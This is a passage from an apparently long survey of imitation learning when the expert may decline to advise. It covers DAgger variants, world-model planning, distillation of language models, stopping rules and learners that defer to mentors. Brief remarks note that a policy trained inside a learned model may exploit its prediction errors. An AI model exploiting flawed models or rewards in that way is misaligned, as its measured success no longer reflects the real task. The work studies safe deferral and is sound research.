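
Even without an obstacle, some of the expert's states can be more useful than others. In a larger maze, practice from the expert's short trajectories, which covered states closer to the goals, worked about as well as practice from all of them. The learner failed when it started only from the long trajectories.

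Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also give a condition under which resets to the expert's states do work for such a learner. Let ε_Π be the improvement that the learner's class of policies can miss. To calculate it, take the largest average gain available from choosing better actions in the expert's states, subtract the largest gain that any policy in the class can achieve, and find the worst case over all current policies and reward functions. The regret is then at most

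Tε_Π + T²ε + T√(ln|F| / n),

where n is the number of rounds of the game. More practice reduces the second and third terms but not the first. If ε_Π is about 1 regardless of the horizon, the first term grows only in proportion to T. If the class can miss nearly everything, ε_Π can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again.

Without such a condition, even an expert who never refuses may not help much. The paper cites a 2024 lower bound for tasks with two actions and up to 2^T candidate policies. To get close to the best possible reward, a learner may need to question the expert or query the simulator about as many times as there are candidates. This holds even if the expert reports the long-term value of any action in any state, which is more than the expert in DAgger provides.

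The maze suggests that K itself can be the wrong target when the expert may abstain. The expert would answer every question along the blocked route and perhaps none along the open one. The learner should aim for states from which it can complete the task on its own, whether or not the expert knows them. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out the learner's ability to recover from its own mistakes, so it gives little guidance on choosing such states.

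### Searching with a learned model

Instead of learning a fixed response to every mistake, a learner can predict where its actions will lead and look for a way back when it needs one. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, trained a robot to do this with two components. A **world model** predicts the states that a sequence of actions will produce, and a reward model scores those states by how much they resemble the expert's. In use, their system SAILOR works as follows:

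1. A policy cloned from the expert's recordings proposes the next eight actions.
2. A planner makes 256 random variations of this plan.
3. The world model predicts the states z₀, z₁, … that each variation would lead to.
4. The planner gives each variation a score and concentrates on those that score well, repeating this a few times.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan and starts again.

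For a plan of k steps, the score is

R(z₀) + γR(z₁) + … + γ^(k−1)R(z_(k−1)) + γ^k V(z_k),

where R is the reward model, V estimates what will follow after the plan ends, and γ is slightly below 1. Five networks estimate V, and the planner lowers the score when they disagree, which discourages it from heading into states it knows little about.

The robot spends about a fifth of its practice running the cloned policy, so that both models learn about the mistakes this policy makes. It then practises with the planner and keeps updating the models. From time to time, the planner chooses actions for states the robot has recently visited, and the cloned policy trains on those actions. This amounts to DAgger with the planner replacing the expert. The planner always returns an action, so it can label any state outside K, although the label may be wrong.

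Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, where it consistently did better than policies cloned from the same recordings. Giving the cloned policies five to ten times as many recordings did not close the gap, and their performance levelled off after about 100 recordings. A method that practised without a world model did worse than SAILOR even with five times as much practice. SAILOR's planner did not get worse when it considered eight times as many variations, so more searching did not seem to turn up plans that the reward model overrated.

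The world model is reliable only near states that the expert or the learner has visited. These include states the learner reaches through its frequent mistakes, but a new kind of mistake can lead to states where the model predicts poorly. *Dream to Remember* (2026) describes this problem in a world model that reproduced the dynamics of its training tasks but not those of the target tasks. The researchers expected a policy trained inside the model to exploit its prediction errors, so they trained the policy in the actual environment and used the model only to rehearse earlier tasks. In another test, giving more weight to copying the demonstrations sped up learning and raised the success rate, while too little weight could let the policy exploit the model.

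Errors in a model of the scene can also hide the need for recovery. In *RESET* (2026), robots practised in reconstructed scenes with deliberate errors. Most errors did little harm, but in one scene the table was 2 centimetres too low. A cup-stacking program happened to release the cups at the right height for this table and succeeded in 98% of practice attempts. The robot therefore had almost no failures to learn from, even though the program would have worked less well with the real table.

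One remedy is to collect more data about the states between a mistake and the expert's path. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) uses a second policy to explore uncertain states, considering whether the model predicts that the learner can recover from them. The main policy then benefits from a better model without having to explore during use. This could partly make up for the expert's missing advice, but the second policy chooses where to explore using the same model that its exploration is meant to improve.

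### Asking only at critical moments

Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers*, studied an expert who knows something the learner cannot see. In one task, a robot has to find an object in one of three drawers. The expert knows which drawer holds the object and goes straight to it, while the learner has to search. DAgger failed completely because the expert gave conflicting labels. When all three drawers are shut, the learner always sees the same thing, but the expert sends it to a different drawer depending on where the object is.

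Their first method, CritiQ, avoids most of these conflicts by asking fewer questions. A neural network learns to distinguish the learner's states from the expert's, and the learner asks for advice only when a state looks unlike the expert's. For example, the expert never opens an empty drawer, so the learner asks after opening one. It learns from the answers to go on to another drawer.

These are also the questions an abstaining expert is most likely to refuse. If K contained only the expert's path and the network classified every state correctly, the expert would refuse all of them. The learner would still have something to learn from, because it is also trained to make its behaviour hard to distinguish from the expert's. But that training rewards going straight to the right drawer, which the learner cannot do without knowing where the object is.

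The second method, ReTRy, uses trial and error, with a reward for completing the task:

1. Start the learner from states that the expert has visited, and let it practise.
2. Record the states it reaches.
3. Let the expert take over from some of these states and finish the task.
4. Add the states the expert passes through to the set of starting points, and repeat.

The new starting points include states from which the expert has recovered, so the learner gets to practise what comes after a mistake. An abstaining expert could take over only from states inside K, so if K is closed, all the new starting points would also lie inside it. The learner could still practise beyond K, because the reward does not depend on the expert, but it would have to return without the expert's help. ReTRy would therefore lose some efficiency with an abstaining expert, whereas CritiQ could lose nearly all its corrections.

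ReTRy succeeded almost every time in three simulated search tasks and in all 12 attempts with real drawers. CritiQ found the object in 78% of simulated drawer searches and 66% of real ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning never succeeded in two of the simulated tasks and succeeded 65% of the time in the third. Kim and colleagues recommend CritiQ when training time is short and the expert is nearly optimal, and ReTRy for longer tasks or weaker experts. We can infer little about the bicycle from either comparison, because its learner sees the full state but receives no reward.

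### When there is no way back

All these methods fail if the learner cannot undo its mistake. For example, if the learner cannot right a fallen bicycle, RECO finds no route back to familiar states, and every plan available to SAILOR's planner ends with the bicycle on the ground. Irreversible mistakes also interfere with practice, because a learner that cannot start again gets no more experience of riding.

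*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) measures this second effect in five physics simulators with adjustable reversibility. As mistakes became harder to undo, learners that had to continue from wherever they ended up became permanently stuck, while learners that started afresh each episode kept improving. Tests in reversible environments with the same geometry showed that the learners got stuck because of irreversibility, not task difficulty.

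The researchers also tested a safety system that detects danger and tries to steer the robot away. It detected danger accurately, but it could prevent failure only when the robot was physically able to avoid the trap. Otherwise, it served as an early warning to call a human. If that human may decline to advise, the warning has to come while the learner is still in K.

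## Forced answers compared with refusals

The comparisons so far assumed that an expert who always answers gives the right action π\*(s) in every state. Methods such as OVI, which ask the expert about states the expert never visits, depend on this assumption. But the expert may have to guess, for example when a robot calls for help too late. If the answers are poor, a refusal may be better for the learner because it adds no wrong labels to the training data.

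### People labelling a robot's mistakes

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways for a person to teach a robot: human-centric sampling, which is behaviour cloning, and robot-centric sampling, for which it used DAgger.

Ten students who were familiar with robotics taught a robot arm to separate one block from a cluster of four. The robot succeeded if the centre of a block ended up at least 10 centimetres from the others. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations to train one learner and labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts, in two rounds of 20, to train another. To label an attempt, they watched it at half speed and used a mouse to show how the arm should have turned and extended.

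The learners that had only demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of test attempts, and those with labels in about 40%. One explanation Laskey and colleagues give is that the robot's mistakes took it into states that needed complicated corrections, such as backing away from the blocks, which were hard to learn. On held-out examples, the learners with labels had an average error of 3.4 millimetres when extending the arm, compared with 2.1 millimetres for those with only demonstrations.

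The students also had trouble with labelling. Five of them gave new demonstrations and then tried to reproduce their own movements with the mouse. The correlation between the original and reproduced movements was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extension. The states came from the students' own demonstrations, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the mismatch. An expert who declined to label unfamiliar states would probably still have mislabelled familiar ones. HG-DAgger avoids this difficulty by letting the expert take control.

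The study is good evidence that off-path labels from people can be worse than additional demonstrations. It does not show how much of the harm came from unfamiliar states, or how the learners would have done if the students could have declined to label some of those states.

Random mistakes seem to matter less than consistent ones. In a simulated grid world, Laskey and colleagues replaced 30% of a perfect supervisor's labels with random actions. Both kinds of learner needed more data but still approached the supervisor's performance, at similar rates. Random errors cancel out over many labels for similar states, but if a person makes the same wrong guess every time, further labels reinforce it.

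### Correct answers that mislead

An expert's advice in states off its own path can harm the learner even when the advice is correct. In another simulation by Laskey and colleagues, a moving point had to reach a target, and in one region it became four times as heavy. The supervisor used one linear rule for the ordinary region and another for the heavy one, but the learner could represent only one rule. The demonstrations stayed in the ordinary region, and a learner trained on them matched the supervisor. When trained with DAgger, the learner strayed into the heavy region, and fitting one rule to the supervisor's answers from both regions produced a rule that worked in neither.

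An expert who refused to answer in the heavy region would probably have prevented this, because all the remaining labels would have followed one rule that the learner could represent exactly.

Refusals would not help in a related example, which Laskey and colleagues use to prove that DAgger can fail even with unlimited data. The learner passes three forks and must choose between two policies, "always left" and "always right". The expert turns left at the first fork, but a left turn there fails one time in four and leads to the right-hand side. At the other two forks, the expert goes right on the right-hand side and left on the left-hand side. "Always left" is the better policy, since it disagrees with the expert 0.5 times per run on average, compared with once for "always right".

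Suppose the learner starts with a single demonstration. With a 25% chance, that demonstration runs down the right-hand side and contains one left turn and two right turns. DAgger then chooses "always right", so every later run goes down the right-hand side and collects the same three labels. Behaviour cloning recovers because most further demonstrations go left. DAgger would still be stuck if the expert could abstain, because the expert's own runs sometimes enter the right-hand side, so it would answer every question there.

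### Advisers that answer only when confident

Artificial advisers can use a formula to decide when to decline. *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Da Silva, Glatt and Costa, 2017) studies three simulated footballers learning to score against a skilled goalkeeper. The players learn by trial and error from rewards and can advise one another, although none is an expert at the start.

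A player that has visited a state n times asks for advice with probability 1.5^(−√n). A teammate, using its own visit count for the same state, answers with probability

1 − 2.5^(−√n · g),

where g is the gap between its estimated values for the best and worst actions. If no teammate answers, the player explores as usual.

After 16 visits, a player asks 20% of the time. A teammate with 16 visits answers 84% of the time if g is 0.5, but 31% of the time if g is 0.1. A teammate that has never seen the state always declines. The formula therefore covers refusals because the teammate does not know what to do and refusals because the choice of action does not matter.

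The researchers compared this rule with an older method, in which each player had a fixed adviser that gave advice whenever g exceeded 0.01, no matter how little the adviser had practised. Between about 100 and 750 episodes of training, players with this adviser scored significantly less often than players with no advice, and afterwards they did no better. From about episode 1,400 until training ended at episode 5,000, players using the confidence rule did significantly better than players with no advice. They used less than 40% of the advice they were allowed.

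The older method did harm early on even when one of the three players had practised beforehand, because the other two still gave bad advice. The methods also differ in who starts the exchange and who advises whom, so the refusals may not explain the whole difference. But the experiment shows that unreliable advice can be worse than no advice.

Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the learner decide when advice is worth having. Its neural network makes five separate estimates of each action's value. The learner's uncertainty about a state is

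μ(s) = average over actions a of the variance of Q₁(s, a), …, Q₅(s, a),

and it asks for advice when μ(s) exceeds about 0.1. In a grid maze with an optimal adviser, this worked better than asking at random or not asking. It tied with a method in which the adviser chose the moments, and used less advice. In the video game Pong, where the adviser was a trained program, it beat all three alternatives. The Pong result is less certain, because it comes from 20 runs and the researchers plotted only 60% confidence intervals.

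As with query by committee, the learner may be most uncertain in states where a human expert has no good advice. Unlike the learners in both studies, the bicycle learner cannot find out from rewards that advice was bad, so it depends much more on the expert to decline rather than guess.

### Scoring text that the teacher would not have written

In **on-policy distillation**, a small language model called the student writes an answer to a question, and a larger model called the teacher scores each token (a word or part of a word). The state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. As in DAgger, the expert, here the teacher, gives feedback on states the learner has reached. The teacher never declines, because it can compute a probability for any token after any text, even incoherent text.

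The usual score for a token is

ln(teacher's probability / student's probability).

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.4, the score is −0.22. If the teacher gives it one in a million, the score is −13.1, a penalty more than 58 times as large. The penalty does not show which token would have been better.

In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with two different teachers. With a larger model from the same family, training went smoothly. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, which writes much longer reasoning, the student's answers grew from about 1,200 tokens to the limit of 8,192 within 55 training steps, and its results collapsed.

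The two teachers were fairly close on average. On the student's text, the first teacher's preferred next token matched the student's 89% of the time, and the second teacher's matched 84% of the time. But the log probability ratio varied almost twice as much with the second teacher (a standard deviation of 1.46 against 0.77), so extreme penalties were more common.

Their remedy, TGPO, takes the teacher's most likely next token y in each state s of the student's text and applies behaviour cloning's usual penalty, −ln π(y | s). Because the states come from the student's own text, y is essentially a DAgger label. TGPO combines this penalty with a reward for reaching the correct final answer. The penalty's weight starts at 0.002 and falls steadily to zero by step 200 of 300, so the last third of training relies on the reward alone.

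The table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher.

| Training | Student with 7 billion parameters | Student with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| Teacher's scores only | 25.7 | 16.2 |
| Teacher's scores and reward | 41.7 | 4.7 |
| Reward only | 43.4 | 32.2 |
| TGPO | 45.6 | 33.5 |

In both columns, adding the teacher's scores to the reward gave worse results than using the reward alone, and far worse results for the smaller student. The same teacher helped modestly when it named a token instead. An expert's forced response may therefore fail because of its form, even if the expert has useful information. The larger student scored 44.1 when the weight on the teacher's tokens stayed constant, so it was better to stop using them eventually. Liu and colleagues note that the method suits tasks where a program can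 check the answer, and is harder to apply elsewhere.

### Withholding the teacher's guidance

TGPO uses the teacher's preferred token everywhere in the student's text, but the teacher may be less reliable in some places than in others. *O2PD* (Zu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested this on 500 mathematics problems. Working alone, the student solved 73.8% and the teacher 85.8%. When the teacher had to continue from an opening the student had written, its success rate fell, and it fell further with longer openings.

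Zu and colleagues apply the teacher's guidance only to the first 20% of each response, in effect treating the teacher as if it had refused to advise on the other 80%. Training on this opening brought the student closer to the teacher in the rest of the response, and worked better than training on the whole response. Their full method, which also changes how the student learns from each token, improved average scores by up to 5.29 points over standard distillation.

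Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that the decline depends on whether the student's response is correct. Their teacher is the same model as the student but is also given a reference solution. When the teacher continued from the opening of an incorrect response, its success rate fell as the opening got longer. With correct responses, the rate stayed level or rose. So the teacher can still be competent on text the student wrote, just as K can extend beyond the expert's path.

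The method keeps the teacher's guidance for the whole of a correct response and stops it partway through an incorrect one. The cutoff depends on entropy, which measures the teacher's uncertainty about each token. Early on, the running average of entropy is about the same for correct and incorrect responses. Later it is higher for incorrect ones, and guidance stops at the last point where the two averages cross. The method improved on uniform guidance for models of several sizes.

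These success rates are weaker evidence of bad advice than they seem. When the student has already written nearly all of an incorrect response, the teacher can change little, so its success rate must fall even if its remaining tokens are good. For the same reason, the rate must rise when the student's response is correct and nearly complete. Better evidence for withholding guidance is that the students learned more without it.

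Other methods limit the teacher's guidance in different ways. According to Wang and colleagues, ESR limits the length of the student's text, Prune-OPD stops when signs of disagreement between teacher and student have accumulated, and IW-OPD weights each token based on the disagreement so far. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) also uses only the opening of the student's text, mainly to save computation, but explores lengthening it during training because later tokens can still carry useful guidance.

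*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) uses a weak and a strong teacher to decide whether to train on each token. It trains on a token only if the student's probability lies between the two teachers' probabilities by some margin, and calls every other case "abstain". Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the student gives a token a probability of 0.4. If the strong teacher gives it 0.6 and the weak one 0.2, the student learns to favour it. If both teachers give it 0.6, the method abstains.

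In all these methods the teacher still answers, and the training procedure discards some of its answers. The procedure therefore needs its own rule for recognising bad answers, which would be unnecessary if the expert knew when to decline. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead improves the answers by training the teacher, before distillation begins, to reach correct solutions from openings the student has written. In the terms of the bicycle example, this enlarges K.

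### Discounting advice the learner cannot reproduce

A learner can give an answer a weight instead of keeping or discarding it. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) does this with ADVISOR, a method designed for experts who see something the learner cannot, like the expert who knew which drawer held the object.

The main example has four doors. The first opens with a fixed code and earns 1 point. One of the other three, chosen anew each time, earns 2 points, and the other two lose 2. The expert knows which door earns 2 points and always picks it. A learner that copies the expert can only choose among those three at random, so it loses 2/3 of a point on average, and it never learns the code for the first door.

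ADVISOR trains two policies side by side. An auxiliary policy only imitates the expert. The main policy, which the learner actually uses, minimises

w(s) · (imitation penalty) + (1 − w(s)) · (reward-based penalty),

where w(s) = e^(−αD) and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's policy and the auxiliary policy in state s, a measure of how far apart their probabilities are. If the expert always picks one action in that state, w(s) is simply the auxiliary policy's probability for that action, raised to the power α. With α = 4, a probability of 95% gives a weight of 0.81. At the doors, the auxiliary policy can do no better than one in three, so the weight is about 0.01 and the learner relies almost entirely on reward. In the tests, ADVISOR learned the code and earned the full point, while the best of the methods that only imitated averaged −0.59.

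Weihs and colleagues also tried an expert that gave random advice near the goal, which is close to guessing outside K. On a lava-crossing task, the best pure imitation method scored 0.02 out of 1, the best fixed combination of imitation and reward 0.74, and ADVISOR 0.94. On a similar task with walls, the scores were 0.05, 0.18 and 0.31. With a sound expert, all three scored at least 0.88 on both tasks.

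The random advice lost its influence because the auxiliary policy could not predict it. A consistent wrong answer would be easy to predict, so if a cycling expert always said "do nothing" about unfamiliar leans, ADVISOR would give that advice nearly full weight. ADVISOR also needs a reward to learn from when it ignores the advice. A learner without a reward could still use the weights to ignore unpredictable answers, but it would then be in the same position as after a refusal.

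The choice of expert can matter as much as the weighting. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, trained learners to assign arriving patients to physicians. The learners did worse when they imitated an expert that knew all future arrivals than when they imitated one that, like them, had to plan under uncertainty.

### A cheap second opinion

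Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, consider a learner with two advisers, a reliable expert whose time is expensive and a free but unreliable rule. Their algorithm, LeaQI, labels the words of a sentence one at a time, for example to mark the names of people and places. When the learner is unsure about a word, LeaQI works as follows:

1. A classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree with the free rule about this word.
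2. If it predicts agreement, the learner trains on the rule's label and usually does not ask the expert.
3. If it predicts disagreement, the learner asks the expert, and the classifier learns from the comparison.

The learner can't detect the classifier's mistakes in step 2 without asking the expert, so LeaQI sometimes asks anyway. The underlying method does so with probability √((m + 1)/t), where t is the number of comparisons so far and m is the number of wrong predictions among them. With three mistakes in 100 comparisons, the probability is 20%.

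The rules were poor. The one for Greek grammar was a dictionary that covered 10% of words and was right about 67% of those. LeaQI still needed fewer expert labels than the alternatives in all three tasks, and did at least as well in two. In the third, finding names, it did slightly worse than a learner that always asked the expert when unsure. Without the occasional extra questions, the final results were much worse in two tasks. When Brantley and colleagues replaced the rule with random labels, the classifier soon learned to ignore them.

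LeaQI learns when to rely on a rule of this kind by comparing the rule's labels with the expert's. It can't do this outside K, where the expert declines to give labels, so its classifier would have to treat a rule tested on gentle leans as equally reliable on steep ones.

### How accurate a forced answer has to be

The following calculation is original and does not come from a published paper. Suppose the learner is in an off-path state where one action is right. The expert's forced answer is right with probability q, and the learner's own fallback choice is right with probability b. A wrong answer from the expert costs L_q points on average, and a wrong choice by the learner costs L_b. Following the expert loses (1 − q)L_q points on average and the fallback loses (1 − b)L_b, so the learner should follow the expert if

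q > 1 − (1 − b) · L_b / L_q.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this simplifies to q > b. A bicycle learner that picks one of the five actions at random is right 20% of the time, so any answer more likely than that to be right is worth following. If its cloned policy is right half the time, the threshold is 50%. If the expert's wrong guesses also tend to be violent turns that lose 20 points, while the learner's own mistakes lose 10, the threshold rises to 75%.

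The threshold is lower if the learner collects many labels before it acts and the expert's errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong actions. With enough labels, the right action will then be the most common one whenever q is above 20%, even if the cloned policy is right more often than a single answer. In the grid world with 30% random labels, about 76% of all labels were still correct, because a random label is sometimes right by chance. With five such labels for a state, at least three are correct 91% of the time. Extra labels don't help if the expert repeats the same wrong guess.

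Whether refusals help depends on which answers the expert withholds. Suppose forced answers are right 90% of the time in half the off-path states and 10% in the other half, while the learner's fallback is right 40% of the time in both.

| Expert's behaviour in these states | Share of right actions |
|---|---|
| Always answers, and the learner follows | 50% |
| Always declines | 40% |
| Declines half of the questions at random | 45% |
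| Declines only where its answers are poor | 65% |

Forced answers beat the fallback on average here, but the learner does even better with an expert who declines in the right states. It would do at least as well with an expert who always answered but said which answers were guesses. The learner could then ignore the guesses when it had to act immediately, and keep them in case enough of them eventually recommended the same action.

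## Learners that stop when advice runs out

A learner can stop acting when the expert has no advice and its own choice would be a guess. To do this well, it needs a rule that halts it before a serious mistake without interrupting normal operation. It also has to be in a state where stopping does no harm.

### Stopping at the first disagreement

SeqRejectron, the algorithm in *Learning When to Stop*, is for a learner whose environment changes after training. The learner cannot ask the expert questions, but it has two sets of recordings of the same expert. Labelled runs from the training environment include states and actions, while runs from the changed environment include only states. For a car, the first set might come from vehicles that log their steering, and the second from dashcam videos in another city. For the bicycle, the first set might come from a smooth road and the second from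 a gravel one.

If no policy involves chance, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep every candidate policy that matches the expert's action in every labelled state.
2. Pick one of them as the base policy, which the learner will follow.
3. Use the state-only runs to choose a small set of other remaining candidates, the **validators**.
4. At each step of a new ride, compare the validators' actions with the base policy's. Continue while they all agree, and stop at the first disagreement.

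Each validator is an alternative explanation of the expert's behaviour. If one disagrees with the base policy, the labelled runs do not determine what the expert would do. The learner does not stop just because a state is new, since the validators may still agree there.

The method has two goals, stated in terms of costs instead of rewards. For example, each step on the ground might cost 1.

- **Completeness:** in the training environment, the learner stops early in at most a fraction ε of runs.
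- **Soundness:** in the changed environment, the learner's average cost before stopping exceeds the expert's by at most ε, when the same stopping rule cuts the expert's runs short.

A learner that always stops at once is sound but useless. One that never stops is complete but may be dangerous.

### An example with three policies

Suppose the bicycle never leans more than 10 degrees in the labelled rides, and three candidates fit them.

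| Candidate | Lean up to 10° | Steeper lean to the left | Steeper lean to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (base policy) | Turn the handlebar | Turn the handlebar | Turn the handlebar |
| B | Turn the handlebar | Shift the body | Turn the handlebar |
| C | Turn the handlebar | Turn the handlebar | Shift the body |

There are ten state-only rides on gravel. The bicycle leans steeply left in four, steeply right in four, and not steeply in the other two.

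With B as the only validator, the learner keeps riding through steep leans to the right. If the expert's policy is C, that is a mistake in four rides out of ten. Using only C fails in the same way if the expert's policy is B. With both validators, the learner stops in time whichever candidate is correct.

The learner now stops in eight rides out of ten, although at most four of those stops are necessary. Soundness does not limit unnecessary stops. The researchers can bound how often the learner stops in the changed environment only when the states the expert visits there resemble those in training.

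Asking the expert one question could remove the need to stop. The expert has ridden through steep leans to the left, so even an expert who declines to advise in unfamiliar states would answer a question about one. If the answer is "shift the body", only B remains, and the learner can follow it everywhere. SeqRejectron does not query the expert, but where an expert is available, states on the expert's own runs where the candidates disagree seem good to ask about.

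### Why a few validators are enough

With a million candidates, using all the remaining ones as validators would probably stop the learner on many ordinary rides. The proof that a small set is enough treats the choice of validators as a game. A challenger picks one remaining candidate and a defender picks k validators, and both may choose at random. The challenger wins a state-only run if its candidate disagrees with the base policy strictly earlier than every validator does.

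By the minimax theorem, the defender can do as well without knowing the challenger's odds as it could if it knew them. So suppose the defender knows the odds and uses them to draw its k validators. The challenger's candidate and the validators are then k + 1 independent draws from one distribution, so each is equally likely to disagree first. The challenger's candidate is therefore strictly first with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

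There is therefore a way to draw k = ⌈1/ρ⌉ validators that keeps the average share of late stops below ρ, whichever remaining candidate is the expert's policy. With ten validators drawn this way, that share is at most 1/11, or about 9%. The number of validators needed does not depend on the horizon or the number of candidates.

If the learner stops in time, it adds no cost, because the base policy and the expert's policy produce the same run until the base policy first departs from the expert's. If it stops late, it adds at most C, the largest possible total cost of a run.

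### How much data it takes

When regret before stopping is measured as a share of C and there are equal numbers of labelled and state-only runs, SeqRejectron needs on the order of log|Π|/ε² of each, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. If costs are sparse, so that C stays small however long the run, the horizon T affects this requirement only through |Π|. In the bicycle example, however, C grows with the length of the ride. A simpler method that makes a separate stopping decision at each step needs T² times as many runs as SeqRejectron, or a million times as many when T = 1,000.

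The theorem's constants are large. With 2^20 candidates, 100,000 labelled runs, a million state-only runs and up to 280 validators, the theorem guarantees at 95% confidence that the learner stops early in at most 7.8% of training runs and that its regret before stopping is at most 8.1% of C. In an unchanged environment, 1,000 recordings were enough to keep departures from the expert to 1.7% of rides.

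When policies involve chance, a single disagreement means less. The learner instead adds up the squared Hellinger distance between its action probabilities and each validator's, and stops when any total exceeds a threshold θ. At each step, this distance is

1 − Σ √(p(a) · q(a)),

where p and q are the two policies' probabilities and the sum covers all actions. If the base policy splits two actions 50–50 and a validator splits them 60–40, the distance is about 0.005. With θ = 0.1, the learner would stop after 20 such steps.

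Random policies also require more data. The researchers prove that the number of labelled examples must grow as 1/ε³ in the worst case, even with one-step episodes, and their method may need 1/ε⁵. Halving ε multiplies the requirement by 4 for deterministic policies. For random policies, it multiplies the lower bound by 8 and the upper bound by 32.

One experiment tested a simplified version on a simulated lunar lander. The learner trained without wind, and the changed environment had a sideways wind and a stronger initial push. With 30 runs of each kind and three validators, the learner could detect the change reliably while almost never interrupting flights in the training environment. But the expert flew the lander after each interruption, so the experiment tested a handover. A lander that stopped steering would probably have crashed.

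### Handing control to a demonstrator

When a learner stops and hands over control, the expert must be able to act in the state the learner has reached. SeqRejectron helps with this, at least for deterministic policies. If the learner stops before departing from what the expert would have done, it is still on the expert's path, so even an expert who abstains in unfamiliar states can take over. The expert can face an unfamiliar state only if the learner stops too late.

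In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study a learner that repeatedly exchanges control with a demonstrator and never gets to start again. The learner assigns each candidate policy a probability and updates it whenever the demonstrator acts. Its leading group contains every candidate whose probability is at least α times the total probability of itself and all candidates ranked above it. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy in this group assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the demonstrator acts with the remaining probability.

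Suppose three leading candidates turn left with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and otherwise do nothing. The learner turns left with probability 0.6, does nothing with probability 0.1 and hands over with probability 0.3.

The guarantee requires the demonstrator's true policy to be among the candidates. If its initial probability is w, it stays in the leading group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 1% and α = 0.01%, that is 99%. In that case, the learner's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's, and anything the demonstrator would never cause, the learner never causes either. Handovers also become rarer. If θ_t is the probability of a handover at step t, the expected sum of θ_t³ over all time is at most

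A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of actions. With five actions and the values above, this is about 10¹⁶, so the bound says little about any realistic period.

The learner did much better in a simulation of a travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It started with about half a million candidate policies and handed over to the demonstrator 487 times on average in 32,768 steps. Clients wanted a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the demonstrator handled about 4% of the recommendations. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

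The theory assumes that the demonstrator has an action for every possible history and takes it immediately when the learner hands over control. If the demonstrator declined, nobody would have chosen an action. The learner could scale up its own action probabilities until they sum to one, but it would lose the caution that the guarantee depends on.

Such refusals should be uncommon under the model of K used here. While the true policy is in the leading group, the learner takes only actions that the demonstrator might take, so it reaches only states that the demonstrator could have reached, and K contains all of these. A real person is less dependable, because they may never have experienced a wobble that their own riding produces once in a million rides.

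### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

A learner may need only to do about as well as its helper, without fully copying its behaviour. When mistakes can be permanent, even this is impossible without outside information. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner cannot tell which is which from what it has already seen.

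In Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the learner has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and its advisor. It delegates to the advisor whenever it cannot be confident that its intended action is safe. For a discount factor γ, regret is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). When γ = 0.9999, these are about 1,000 and 10, ignoring constants. The advisor must avoid permanent traps in every state and always have some minimum chance of taking the best action.

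Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that if the helper's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case a learner must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe. They also give an algorithm that avoids both problems when the helper's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense.

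The 2025 paper extends this to learners that must also achieve high reward. Before acting, the learner finds the nearest state in which it asked for help and the helper chose the action the learner is about to take. If that state is too far away, the learner asks for help again and takes the action the helper chooses. This method relies on **local generalisation**, the assumption that advice from one state becomes only gradually less reliable as the distance to the current state grows.

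The regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements in a state. The bicycle's state has nine measurements, so the exponent is 0.95. The share of steps on which the learner asks falls as T^(−0.05), so reducing it tenfold takes 10²⁰ times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could help a great deal.

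In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use pessimism to make the learner ask for help. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner's model also allows for a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the learner has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted value drops below a threshold, and also at random for stretches of exploration. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that its performance approaches or exceeds that of the best mentor, and that it does not cause any event with a simple description before a mentor has caused it.

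The method is a theoretical ideal that no computer could run exactly. Even around the millionth step, with the theorem's schedule and γ = 0.99, random exploration alone would leave mentors in control about 70% of the time. The mentors need not recognise every danger, but they must know a safe action whenever the learner hands over control.

All these guarantees assume that the learner can get help wherever it asks. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available and leave learning without one to future work.

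### If the helper may decline

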